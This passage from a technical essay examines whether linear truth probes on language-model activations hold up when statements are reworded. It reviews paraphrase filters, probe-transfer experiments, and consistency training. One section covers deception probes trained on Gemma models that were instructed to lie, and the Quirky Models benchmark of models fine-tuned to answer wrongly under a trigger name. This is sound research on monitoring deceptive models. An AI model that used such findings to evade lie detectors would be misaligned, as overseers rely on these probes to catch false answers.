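More elaborate filters have similar gaps. *Say It Another Way* (2025) sets different rules for each kind of edit. A synonym replacement, for example, must keep a sentence-similarity score above 0.75, remain about as predictable to a language model, and match the original's parts of speech more than 70% of the time. Replacing "can" with "will" changes the meaning but could satisfy the last rule, since both are auxiliary verbs. When the researchers compared the filter with human annotators, its errors included paraphrases with a changed meaning.

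A two-way entailment check uses a classifier to test whether each sentence follows from the other. This should catch added and lost details, which usually break the implication in one direction. Faghih and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions and approval from a judge model. Their classifier was trained on MNLI, a dataset that encourages models to rely on shared words, according to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. However, to avoid near copies, they also discarded any candidate that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, which would remove simple word swaps too.

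Judge models used to enforce paraphrase invariance can apply more detailed instructions, but their verdicts depend on how those instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the judge's prompt lowered its agreement score by 0.057 on average for factuality and 0.181 for coherence, beyond the variation between repeated runs. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports low consistency when the prompt is rephrased.

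In one test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requiring a second judge to agree raised human agreement with the filter used by Faghih and colleagues from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The requirement also reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

With GPT-5 as the second judge, GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its most common result 1.98% of the time, down from 3.09%. The rate fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini but rose slightly for the smallest Qwen3 model, from 17.70% to 18.78%. Faghih and colleagues emphasise that the general pattern survived, but bad paraphrases may have caused a substantial part of the small inconsistency in the strongest models. These changes involve only about a dozen questions per model.

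Some studies have used much weaker checks. Navarro Carranza automatically rejected paraphrases that were empty, identical to the original or too short, but these checks don't test meaning. Lunardi and colleagues told the generator to avoid negations, then validated 264,761 paraphrases by how models answered them. Models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, and average accuracy was 54% on both the first and last paraphrases. Neither result rules out changes in meaning, which would also produce more distinct answers and would leave the two accuracies equal if they affected both sets equally. Lunardi and colleagues plan to add manual checks.

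Only human audits directly measure these methods' error rates. The last column below applies the formula from the drift calculation to the worst case, in which every paraphrase that people rejected has the opposite truth value and the errors are spread evenly across clusters.

| Paraphrases | Check before the audit | Human disagreement | Truth's score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Experts | 4.5% | 2.97 |
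| TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues | Judge and two-way entailment | 2.0% | 3.53 |
| SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues | Judge and two-way entailment | 3.1% | 3.28 |
| GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues | Judge and two-way entailment | 7.6% | 2.31 |
| GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues | Two judges and two-way entailment | about 2.3% | 3.46 |
| TruthfulQA, Yu and colleagues | None | 17.0% | 0.61 |

Different people answered slightly different questions in these audits, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, all the filtered sets stay below 9%, the level at which the coarser feature overtook truth in the example. The unfiltered output of Hallucination-R1 could exceed that level.

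Researchers can estimate the drift rate by auditing a sample, but this doesn't remove drift from the rest of the data. The sample doesn't have to be large. With 500 independently chosen pairs, they could measure a 5% flip rate to within about two percentage points.

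## What happens when truth probes are tested on reworded statements

A probe can fail on reworded statements even when their meaning stays the same. The probe may have learned to rely on a surface cue that the rewording removed. Or the model may separate true from false less clearly in the new wording, which would make any probe less accurate. Two kinds of experiment help distinguish these explanations.

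### Fixed and retrained probes

In a fixed-probe test, researchers train a probe on the original statements and apply it unchanged to the reworded ones. In a retrained-probe test, they train a new probe on some of the reworded statements and test it on the rest.

Testing a fixed probe on new data can give very different results from training a new probe on that data. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA and applied them to three other question-answering datasets, which contain different questions rather than paraphrases. For the open model Mistral-7B, the fixed probe's average AUROC was 0.39, which is worse than guessing. New probes trained on each of the three datasets scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The fixed-probe result alone would have made Mistral's activations look uninformative.

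A retrained probe can also succeed by learning a new shortcut from the new text. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored only 0.58 on a set of science questions. But on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers, its retrained probe scored 0.98. GPT-2 probably isn't capable enough to separate those answers by truth that well, so I suspect its probe detected how the hallucinated answers were written.

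Paraphrase invariance requires a single direction that works in every wording, and neither test checks for one directly. Suppose that true statements score +1 and false ones −1 along some direction, and that rewording reverses the signs. A separate probe for each wording would be perfect, but a probe along that direction that classified one wording correctly would misclassify the other. Researchers can check for a shared direction by training one probe on both wordings and testing it on new propositions. Cho and colleagues did something similar with datasets, training on several and testing on one they had left out. Mistral's average rose to 0.81, so its activations contain a direction that works fairly well across datasets.

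### Retrained probes on altered text

Haller and colleagues provide the best evidence that the fault lies in the model. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos, inserting stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then trained new probes on the altered text, using ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The analysis covers more than 2,000 probes.

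Two of the methods compared were a linear probe and a small neural network, both of which read the activation at the final token. The third was to show the model six examples, ask it whether each statement was correct, and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies.

On True-False, a dataset of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B in the original wording. The scores fell as the altered text became more surprising to the model. Haller and colleagues measured surprise by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

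perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 1/50, the perplexity is 50. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, higher-perplexity versions of the dataset tended to contain phrases rarer in that text (correlation of −0.69).

A straight line was fitted to AUROC against average perplexity for each model and dataset. A more negative slope means that AUROC fell faster as the text became more surprising.

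| Model and method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, neural network probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model's own answer | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neural network probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, model's own answer | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |
| OLMo-2 13B, neural network probe | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
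| Gemma-3 4B, neural network probe | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but they can't be standardised in the usual sense, because a standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't be lower than −1. The slopes are therefore useful for comparison but don't translate directly into points of AUROC.

Haller and colleagues tested whether the fall occurred because the models never knew many of the answers. They selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in the ordinary benchmark. The neural network probe scored higher on these questions, but its AUROC fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. The researchers conclude that models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. If they are right, a paraphrase constraint can't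 help probes much with unusual wordings.

### How much of the failure belongs to the model

Most of these alterations are not ordinary paraphrases. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to write text full of stray punctuation. They would have preferred to reword statements into less common forms, but found this hard to automate without changing the meaning. "Australia's capital city is Canberra" is fluent English, and a model probably assigns it at least as high a probability as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The trend Haller and colleagues found therefore predicts only a small drop in probe performance on such paraphrases.

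Typos can remove information as well as change the wording. The researchers made up to five random character edits per statement, which could turn "Surat", a city in India, into a name the model has never seen.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, give some reason to think that unfamiliar names make a truth probe less stable. They kept the wording of statements fixed and changed the labels. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled invented claims, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. Across 16 models, this changed up to 40% of the probe's truth judgments about word definitions, the least stable domain. Relabelling claims from well-known fiction changed at most 8.2%. A probe's boundary between true and untrue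 therefore seems least stable around unfamiliar things, and a typo that makes a familiar name unrecognisable could move a statement into that region.

A low score from a retrained probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model. Haller and colleagues chose the best of six layers for each model using the original text, then kept that layer for the altered text. Another layer might have worked better for a translation or an unusual word order. They read only the final token, and an earlier token may carry more information when the word order changes. The three high-school history topics in MMLU had some of the steepest slopes, between −1.80 and −2.04, compared with −0.57 for sociology. Their questions were about ten times as long, so part of the difference may come from how well the final token represents a long text.

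The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama are especially hard to explain as a loss of knowledge. Its own answers held up better than its neural network probe on all four datasets, and better than its linear probe too. A model computes its answers from its activations, so it must have had access to information that the probes did not recover. The comparison isn't perfect, because the question and the six examples gave the model more text to work with. The 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, however, deteriorated faster than its neural network probe.

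Haller and colleagues suggest that larger models may have less robust representations of truth, but a steeper slope of AUROC against perplexity can have another cause. If noise raises a larger model's perplexity half as much as a smaller model's, the same loss of AUROC produces a slope twice as steep. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that some models lack a consistent truth direction and that more capable models represent truth more strongly, particularly under negation.

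The flat slopes for Gemma may reflect a failed probe rather than a robust one. For the linear probe, both Gemma models had slopes of 0.00 on TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, with standard errors of 0.00. Real AUROC scores almost always vary a little between altered datasets. A probe that failed to train and gave every statement the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5 on every dataset, which would produce these zeros. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama from their comparison of model sizes for a related reason. Its AUROC on the original text was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall.

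Translation also complicates the explanation based on surprise. It barely changed perplexity but reduced AUROC more than that small change would predict, so something other than surprise must explain the loss, such as translation errors or differences in how the model represents each language.

### Negation and what retraining can hide

Negation did not hurt the performance of either kind of retrained probe. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that a probe trained on ordinary statements failed on negated versions of them. Haller and colleagues infer that this failure came from the trained probe, not the model's representation.

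A new probe trained on reworded statements can classify them correctly even if the model's activations don't represent truth, so this test needs a separate name from the one that applies the original probe unchanged. Suppose the activations record only whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France. A probe trained on ordinary statements would learn to label matching pairs true, including "Paris is in France". A new probe trained on negated statements could learn the opposite rule and correctly label "Paris is not in France" false. Both probes would be perfectly accurate, although the activations never represented the truth of the whole sentence.

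When the researchers asked the model itself about negated statements, its AUROC did fall. This would make sense if the activations at the end of the statement kept the association but the model was poor at combining it with "not".

A fixed probe has to apply the same rule to every kind of statement, so it provides a harder test than a probe retrained for each kind. The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that were trained on simple statements and also worked on logical transformations are better evidence for a shared truth direction than separately retrained probes. They also worked on statements whose answers came from examples or outside information in the prompt. But paraphrases can change almost any part of a sentence, whereas logical transformations change it in only a few regular ways.

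### A fixed direction on paraphrased questions

The most severe failure on actual paraphrases is in Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible but incorrect answers. A linear probe then learned to distinguish the two versions by their activations.

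On TruthfulQA, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then applied the original direction to 106 held-out questions, reworded in three ways: replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Synonyms | New structure | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
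| Gemma-2 9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-2 2B, three runs | 1.000 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.550–0.570 | 0.550–0.568 | 0.551–0.571 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends substantially on how the training questions were phrased. But the study does not report a score for the same 106 questions in their original wording, so the drop in score could come from the rewording or from any other difference between the main experiment and the paraphrase test.

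New questions alone are unlikely to explain it. In the main experiment, keeping each question entirely in either the training or the test data lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. A difference in the fine-tuned models is a more plausible explanation, because Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and may have used different fine-tuning settings for the models in the paraphrase test.

The pattern of scores also makes wording an unlikely explanation. The same kind of probe transferred almost perfectly from TruthfulQA to MMLU for four of the five models, although chemistry and history questions differ from TruthfulQA far more than a paraphrase does. It would be strange for a direction to work across that change but fail when a few words were replaced with synonyms. For each model, the scores for the three kinds of rewording were also within 0.02 of each other. If wording were the cause,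 one might expect synonyms to lower scores less than a new sentence structure would, although the scores may have been too close to 0.5 to differ much. A cause that affected all three conditions equally would explain both patterns.

Even with a proper control, this would not directly test a truth probe, because the probe could separate the two versions by traces that fine-tuning left in their activations, without detecting whether an answer was true. Zolfaghari checked for such traces by fine-tuning pairs of models on data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those models apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction this probe used was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, so the traces don't fully explain the original result. It would reveal more about truth to repeat the paraphrase test with the best probes from before any fine-tuning, although these separated correct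 from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84.

### Adding set phrases to answers

Cho and colleagues found almost no loss on reworded answers, but their paraphrases were very mild. They kept the original of each correct and incorrect answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions and added four versions, which began with "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,".

They then compared how much Qwen2-7B's activations varied between versions of the same answer and between different answers. The variance was 243 between versions of the same answer and 4,224 between different answers. They measured both in a small subspace chosen to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which raises the second figure. Still, the added phrases moved the activations much less than changing the answer did.

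A probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on modified answers to new questions. On new questions with unmodified answers, the main probe for the same model scored 0.94 and several other setups scored about 0.90, so the added phrases had little or no effect that the experiment could detect. Cho and colleagues attribute some of the drop from the probe's training score of 0.998 to the paraphrases, but the training score is the wrong baseline because a probe usually does worse on new questions in any wording.

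Cho and colleagues treat this as evidence that the probe detects correctness instead of style. That goes too far, because every version keeps the whole original answer, including its last word, where they read the activation. If a true answer contains "nothing", for example, so do all five versions. The experiment shows that a short introductory phrase doesn't mislead the probe, but the probe could still rely on the wording cues that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA.

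Neither experiment settles how truth probes perform on ordinary paraphrases. Zolfaghari reworded statements substantially but lacked the necessary control, while Cho and colleagues had a suitable baseline but barely changed the wording.

### Designing a better test

A better test would use the same held-out propositions in their original and reworded forms, with the same model, layer and token position. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of rewording. All versions of a proposition must be in the same data split, because a probe trained on one version may recognise another.

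Testing the same propositions in both wordings also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a probe is about 90% accurate on 500 propositions, and rewording changes whether it is right on 10% of them. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy is then about 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 3.7 points for two separate sets of 500 propositions.

Researchers should also keep the original threshold between "true" and "false" and count how many verdicts change, because AUROC can miss these changes.

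Average accuracy can hide a lot of inconsistency. A probe that is 90% accurate in each of five wordings could be right in all five for as many as 90% of propositions, if its errors always fall on the same ones, or as few as 50%, if it never gets the same proposition wrong twice. The share of propositions that a probe gets right in every wording distinguishes these cases, but this worst-case score can fall as wordings are added. A probe that makes independent errors 5% of the time would be right in all five wordings for 77% of propositions, but in all 20 wordings for only 36%. Researchers should therefore compare probes on the same number of paraphrases.

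Consistency across paraphrases has to be reported with accuracy, because a probe that labels every statement true is perfectly consistent. The test also needs minimal pairs, in which a small edit, such as swapping two names, changes the truth value. A good truth probe's output should change after the swap but not after a paraphrase, even if the paraphrase changes more words.

The table below shows how five idealised probes would perform. Half the statements are true, and each appears in its original wording and in four paraphrases. The wording shortcut predicts truth perfectly on the original text but only at chance after rewording. The word-association probe detects only whether familiar words occur together, which in this dataset happens to be the case in the true statements and not in the false ones. Neither probe responds to the edit in a minimal pair.

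| What the probe detects | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, paraphrases | Right in all five wordings | Agreement between wordings | Both statements in a minimal pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "true") | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| A wording shortcut | 100% | 50% | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| Word associations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| An opinion that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
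| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without minimal pairs, the word-association probe would look exactly like the truth probe. The opinion probe is harder to detect because it is consistent and responds to changes in meaning. The researchers can see its errors here only because they know the right answers.

### Interpreting a pass or a failure

If a fixed probe passes this test, its verdicts don't depend much on the wording features that the paraphrases changed, though they could still depend on features that the paraphrases kept. A pass on added phrases is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on free rewording, which is itself little evidence about other styles, such as dialogue. The number of clusters also matters, because a probe that keeps the right verdict throughout 300 clusters could still fail on about 1% of similar ones.

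If the fixed probe fails on paraphrases but passes on the original wording of the same propositions, the rewording caused the failure. Researchers should first check a sample for meaning drift, because a probe's output should change if the paraphrase has a different truth value. If the paraphrases are sound, they can then train a single probe on both wordings. Success on new propositions, including minimal pairs, would mean that the activations contain a direction that works for both wordings, and that better training, such as training with a paraphrase constraint, could find it.

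If separate probes work for each wording but no single linear probe works for both, the model may represent truth in different directions for different wordings. A linear probe with a strong paraphrase constraint would then lose accuracy on at least one wording. A non-linear probe might work for both, but it could also learn shortcuts more easily.

If even a retrained probe fails, researchers can try other layers and token positions, and ask the model itself about the same reworded statements. If the model still answers correctly, the information is available somewhere and the probe is reading the wrong place. If the model also answers wrongly, it may not represent the fact in that wording, or it may represent the fact but fail to express it, and the probe's failure doesn't show which.

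## Whether training with paraphrases makes better probes

A paraphrase constraint can improve a probe only if the activations contain a truth direction that works across wordings and that ordinary training misses. EleutherAI trained VINC-S probes with different weights on the invariance term and found at most a slight benefit.

### The Quirky Models benchmark

EleutherAI used a benchmark by Mallen and colleagues that has 12 tasks, each with two possible answers. Five are about arithmetic and three about cities, and the others cover science, book authors, the sentiment of reviews, and whether one sentence implies another. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each task separately, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follows a fixed wrong rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, the wrong rule is to treat a sum as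 correct when its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

The main test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. These are the easiest and hardest quarters of a task's questions, ranked, for example, by the size of the numbers. This imitates the problem of ELK, where people can check only the easy answers. The score is the probe's AUROC against the correct answers.

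Earlier results on the benchmark gave some reason to try a method like VINC-S. Labelled probes sometimes followed Bob's rule in later layers. The label-free probes, CCS and CRC-TPC, rarely did, but they were less accurate on Alice's questions. Mallen and colleagues suggested that a labelled method with the same tendency as the label-free ones might do better than either. They also listed invariance to paraphrase among the properties of truth that could help researchers find such a probe.

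### How VINC-S performed

EleutherAI varied the weights on the four terms of VINC-S and used two of its special cases as baselines. It produced the paraphrases from templates. In the "standardised" set, the varied wordings all sit inside a common frame that ends by asking whether the statement is factually correct. These are the average scores with standardised templates, over all tasks and layers:

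| Probe | Terms used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | Confidence, without negation consistency | 0.648 |
| Difference-in-means | Supervision only | 0.63 |
| CRC-TPC | Confidence and negation consistency | 0.611 |

The scores are low partly because the average includes early layers, which contain little information about the answer. EleutherAI averaged over all layers because its first comparison, at the earliest informative layer, had shown little difference between the methods. At that layer, every combination of terms worked well as long as it included confidence. The earliest informative layer is the first where a probe's lead over guessing reaches 95% of its maximum, measured on the kind of question the probe trained on. If guessing scores 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, it is the first layer to reach 0.88.

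EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and that all the effects were small. The averages provide even less support for the constraint. The 0.648 average covers all settings with the confidence term and without negation consistency, including some with no invariance term. Its lead over CRC-TPC could therefore come from dropping negation consistency alone, a term EleutherAI found harmful when it looked at all layers.

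That finding is surprising, since negation consistency is the basis of CCS. One possible explanation is that EleutherAI's test took the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores, which cancels anything the two scores share. A probe trained without the consistency term therefore still benefited from contrast pairs when tested. Averaging over paraphrases at test time may likewise have made the invariance term largely redundant.

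EleutherAI also warned that the probes read activations unlike those that fine-tuning had shaped. Fine-tuning had trained the models to predict an answer from the last token of the prompt, but a contrast pair adds an answer to the prompt, and the probe reads the activation at that answer. This probably didn't ruin the test. In the original experiments, logistic regression recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts with contrast pairs, and 68% when it read the end of the prompt. The baselines in the VINC-S test also used contrast pairs, so the problem should have affected them too.

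### Why the benchmark may understate the benefit

The benchmark mostly tests for an error that paraphrase invariance can't prevent. Whether a sum's first digit is one too high doesn't depend on how the question is worded, so a probe that followed Bob's rule would be perfectly invariant. Three of Bob's rules do depend on wording, including one based on whether a sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". But the templates reword the question around that sentence and probably leave the sentence unchanged.

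The published scores also measure transfer from Alice to Bob rather than to new phrasings, where the constraint should help most. Mallen and colleagues did show that wording can seriously impair label-free probes. Using Mistral 7B, they compared a single template, a random mixture of ten or more templates, and the standardised set. The table gives the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts that each probe recovered. All the probes used contrast pairs.

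| Probe | One template | Mixed templates | Standardised templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-TPC | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| Difference-in-means | 87% | 71% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 87% | 83% | 65% |

Mixing the templates, so that each question appeared in only one randomly chosen wording, made the label-free probes almost useless but reduced the labelled probes' performance much less. The first row of the two-feature illustration has the same setup, and there CRC-TPC detected wording instead of truth. The language models answered about as well as before, so the problem was probably in the probes.

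Putting the varied text in a common frame restored most of the performance without an invariance penalty. This left less for a penalty to improve, and the 0.648 result comes from templates of this kind, so mixed templates are a better place to look for a benefit. Researchers can add a frame to any statement they want to check, but this is harder when a probe monitors text as a model writes it, so a penalty that worked would still be useful there.

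The frame also seemed to help with unlabelled data. With a single template, training CRC-TPC on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones, reduced the share it recovered from 59% to 35%. With standardised templates, the same change raised the share from 64% to 67%. This result is from one model, and either the varied text or the frame's explicit question about factual correctness could explain it.

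### A negative result from fine-tuning

EleutherAI cited one other piece of evidence against paraphrase invariance, from OpenAI's 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation. These tested how far a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels could outperform the weaker one. In one variant, the strong model rephrased each input, and an additional loss penalised it when its predictions for the two versions differed. This did not improve results on the datasets tried.

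The result is only weak evidence about probes. The researchers fine-tuned whole models, which can change what the models represent, whereas a probe only selects among directions that already exist. They also used a selected subset of the language datasets, hadn't fully tuned the method, and gave no figures for the result.

It does fit the case against the constraint, though. If a weak teacher is wrong about a topic, it will often be wrong in the same way after rephrasing, so a student that copies the teacher's mistakes can be perfectly consistent. A different loss, which encouraged the strong model to stick to its own confident answers, raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between teacher and student. The experiments could therefore detect a useful loss.

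### Training deception probes on several styles

Probes trained with labels on varied text have produced better results. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. A system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) told the models either to answer factual questions honestly or to lie. A linear probe learned to distinguish honest answers from lies using the activation at the last token, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model.

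Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a small child's. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. Kumar next trained probes on the plain answers plus answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. On these unseen styles, the largest model's probe scored 0.983.

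The table compares average scores on the four unseen styles. The difference between 0.485 and 0.983 greatly overstates the benefit of the varied training data, because the first score comes from a probe at layer 27 and the second from a probe at layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921.

| Model | Plain training, original style test | Plain training, repeated with the style-trained probe | Style training |
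|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Almost nine-tenths of the larger model's apparent improvement therefore occurred without any training on styles. The smaller model's plain probe also did much better the second time, with its score on robotic answers, for example, rising from 0.542 to 0.993. Kumar attributes the larger model's discrepancy to the change of layer but doesn't explain the smaller model's.

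Kumar concludes that the collapse at 27 billion parameters was an artefact of narrow training data. But in the repeated test, the plain probe didn't collapse, even though its training data was equally narrow. The choice of layer seems to have mattered more, although something else may have changed between the two tests.

Style training still gave a worthwhile gain in the fair comparison, raising AUROC from 0.921 to 0.983. This cut the share of pairs of honest and deceptive answers that the probe ranks the wrong way round from 7.9% to 1.7%. Most of the gain came from sarcastic answers, where the score rose from 0.793 to 0.932, and Shakespearean ones, where it rose from 0.902 to 0.999. Some of the gain may be due to more training data, since Kumar added the styled answers to the plain ones and reports no control with the same number of extra plain answers.

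Kumar acknowledges that these probes probably detect the deceptive prompt rather than whether the answer is false. Between 29% and 41% of the supposed lies contained the correct answer because the model failed to lie as instructed. A truth probe should score those answers like honest ones. But the plain probe for the largest model separated failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, and successful lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000. For the smaller model's probe, these figures were 0.999 and 0.998.

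Adding more styles couldn't correct this. In the style tests, every deceptive prompt began with "Deliberately give a false answer" and every honest one with "Answer honestly". These instructions predicted the label equally well in every style, from pirate speech to plain English, so nothing in the training data discouraged the probe from relying on them.

### Labelled examples and unlabelled agreement

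Kumar's probes had a label for every styled answer, while the invariance term in VINC-S uses no labels. The two approaches are more closely related than they look. Suppose a probe gives the scores s₁, …, sₖ to k phrasings of a proposition, and the label y is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If training uses squared error, the average error over the phrasings splits into two parts:

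average of (sⱼ − y)² = (s̄ − y)² + Var(s)

Here s̄ is the average score. For a true proposition with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the left side is (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13. The average score is 0.7, so the terms on the right are 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.13.

The variance is the same quantity that VINC-S penalises as spread. Training on labelled paraphrases therefore already pushes a probe towards paraphrase invariance, and at the same time it pushes the average score towards the right answer. (Logistic regression uses a different loss that doesn't split so neatly, but for a given average score before conversion to a probability, disagreement between phrasings still makes its loss larger.)

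Without labels, only the variance remains, and it does not push the average score towards the right answer. When researchers have labels, adding paraphrases to the training data should therefore do much of what the penalty is meant to do, without another weight to tune. Labelled examples can also break associations that survive rewording, as they did for compliance in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

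The penalty can be used on propositions that nobody can label. A researcher could train on labels for easy questions and apply the penalty to paraphrases of hard ones. The VINC-S objective allows this, but the main test on the Quirky Models benchmark trained probes on Alice's easy questions, for which labels were available, so it did not test this use of the penalty.

### Training the whole model to agree

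Researchers have also trained language models themselves to give the same answer across wordings. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced swarm distillation, a method that needs no labels. It gives the model the same question under two differently worded prompts and uses the answer probabilities from one as the training target for the other, repeating this over many pairs of prompts.

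Giving the same answer to every question would satisfy this objective perfectly, and BERT-base had moved in that direction when Elazar and colleagues trained it with a penalty for disagreement alone. Zhou and colleagues took two precautions. They trained only a small number of added parameters, and they chose when to stop training by a measure of agreement called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

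P is the share of prompt pairs that get the same answer, and Pₑ is the share that would by chance, given how often the model uses each answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and its answers match on 90% of pairs. Then Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.8. If it answers "yes" 95% of the time, Pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so even 92% agreement gives a κ of only 0.16. The same measure would work for a probe's outputs on paraphrases, since a probe couldn't get a high κ just by labeling almost everything true.

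Swarm distillation raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0 model on 9 of 11 datasets. The table shows four of the results, with T0's answers based on its average probabilities across the prompts.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 64.6% | 75.2% | 0.644 | 0.662 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best continuation | 27.8% | 34.2% | 0.164 | 0.402 |
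| ANLI R1 | A harder test of implication | 34.6% | 38.4% | 0.221 | 0.145 |
| WSC | What does a pronoun refer to? | 69.2% | 58.3% | 0.255 | 0.462 |

On WSC, the model's answers agreed much more across prompts after training, but more of them were wrong. Agreement and accuracy moved in opposite directions on five of the 11 datasets, although some of the changes were small. Greater agreement was therefore an unreliable sign of greater accuracy, even though the measure of agreement was designed to penalise constant answers.

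Zhou and colleagues attribute the WSC result to stopping training at the wrong point. When they used labels to choose the stopping point, swarm distillation improved accuracy on all 11 datasets. In a control, they trained each prompt only on its own predictions. The control reached 64.9% on RTE, so agreement between prompts explains nearly all of the gain on that dataset. On COPA, which tests cause and effect, the control reached 82.3% and swarm distillation 82.7%, both up from 78.0%, so agreement added very little.

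A newer method, from *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), replaces agreement between pairs with a majority vote. It treats the answer a model gives to more than half the wordings of a question as if it were the correct label, and skips the question if no answer has a majority. A further loss moves the predictions for the other wordings towards the predictions that support the majority answer most confidently.

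Across 11 datasets, this raised agreement by 11.62% on average and F₁ (an accuracy measure that balances false positives against misses) by 8.94%. Training on the majority answer alone raised F₁ by 8.36%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the vote rather than the loss that aligns the wordings. The method also helped with wordings not used in training. In the same tests, swarm distillation raised F₁ by 1.40% and slightly reduced agreement. Hejabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which swarm distillation made models more consistent but less accurate.

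A majority vote helps only when the majority is right. If a model answers each of five wordings correctly with probability 0.6, independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4 and all the errors are the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and training on it would strengthen the error. Real errors are also not independent. On SimpleQA, taking the most common result across wordings raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by only one point, so training on a vote would have corrected few of its mistakes. Even fine-tuning on the paraphrases from Hallucination-R1 with correct answers as labels made the model more consistent without helping it recall more facts.

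These methods can improve a model's answers, but they are a poor substitute for a better probe. Training a probe with a paraphrase constraint doesn't change the model, so researchers can still compare the model's answers across wordings and treat disagreement as a warning. Training the model to answer every wording the same way could remove that warning on questions where the majority answer is wrong.
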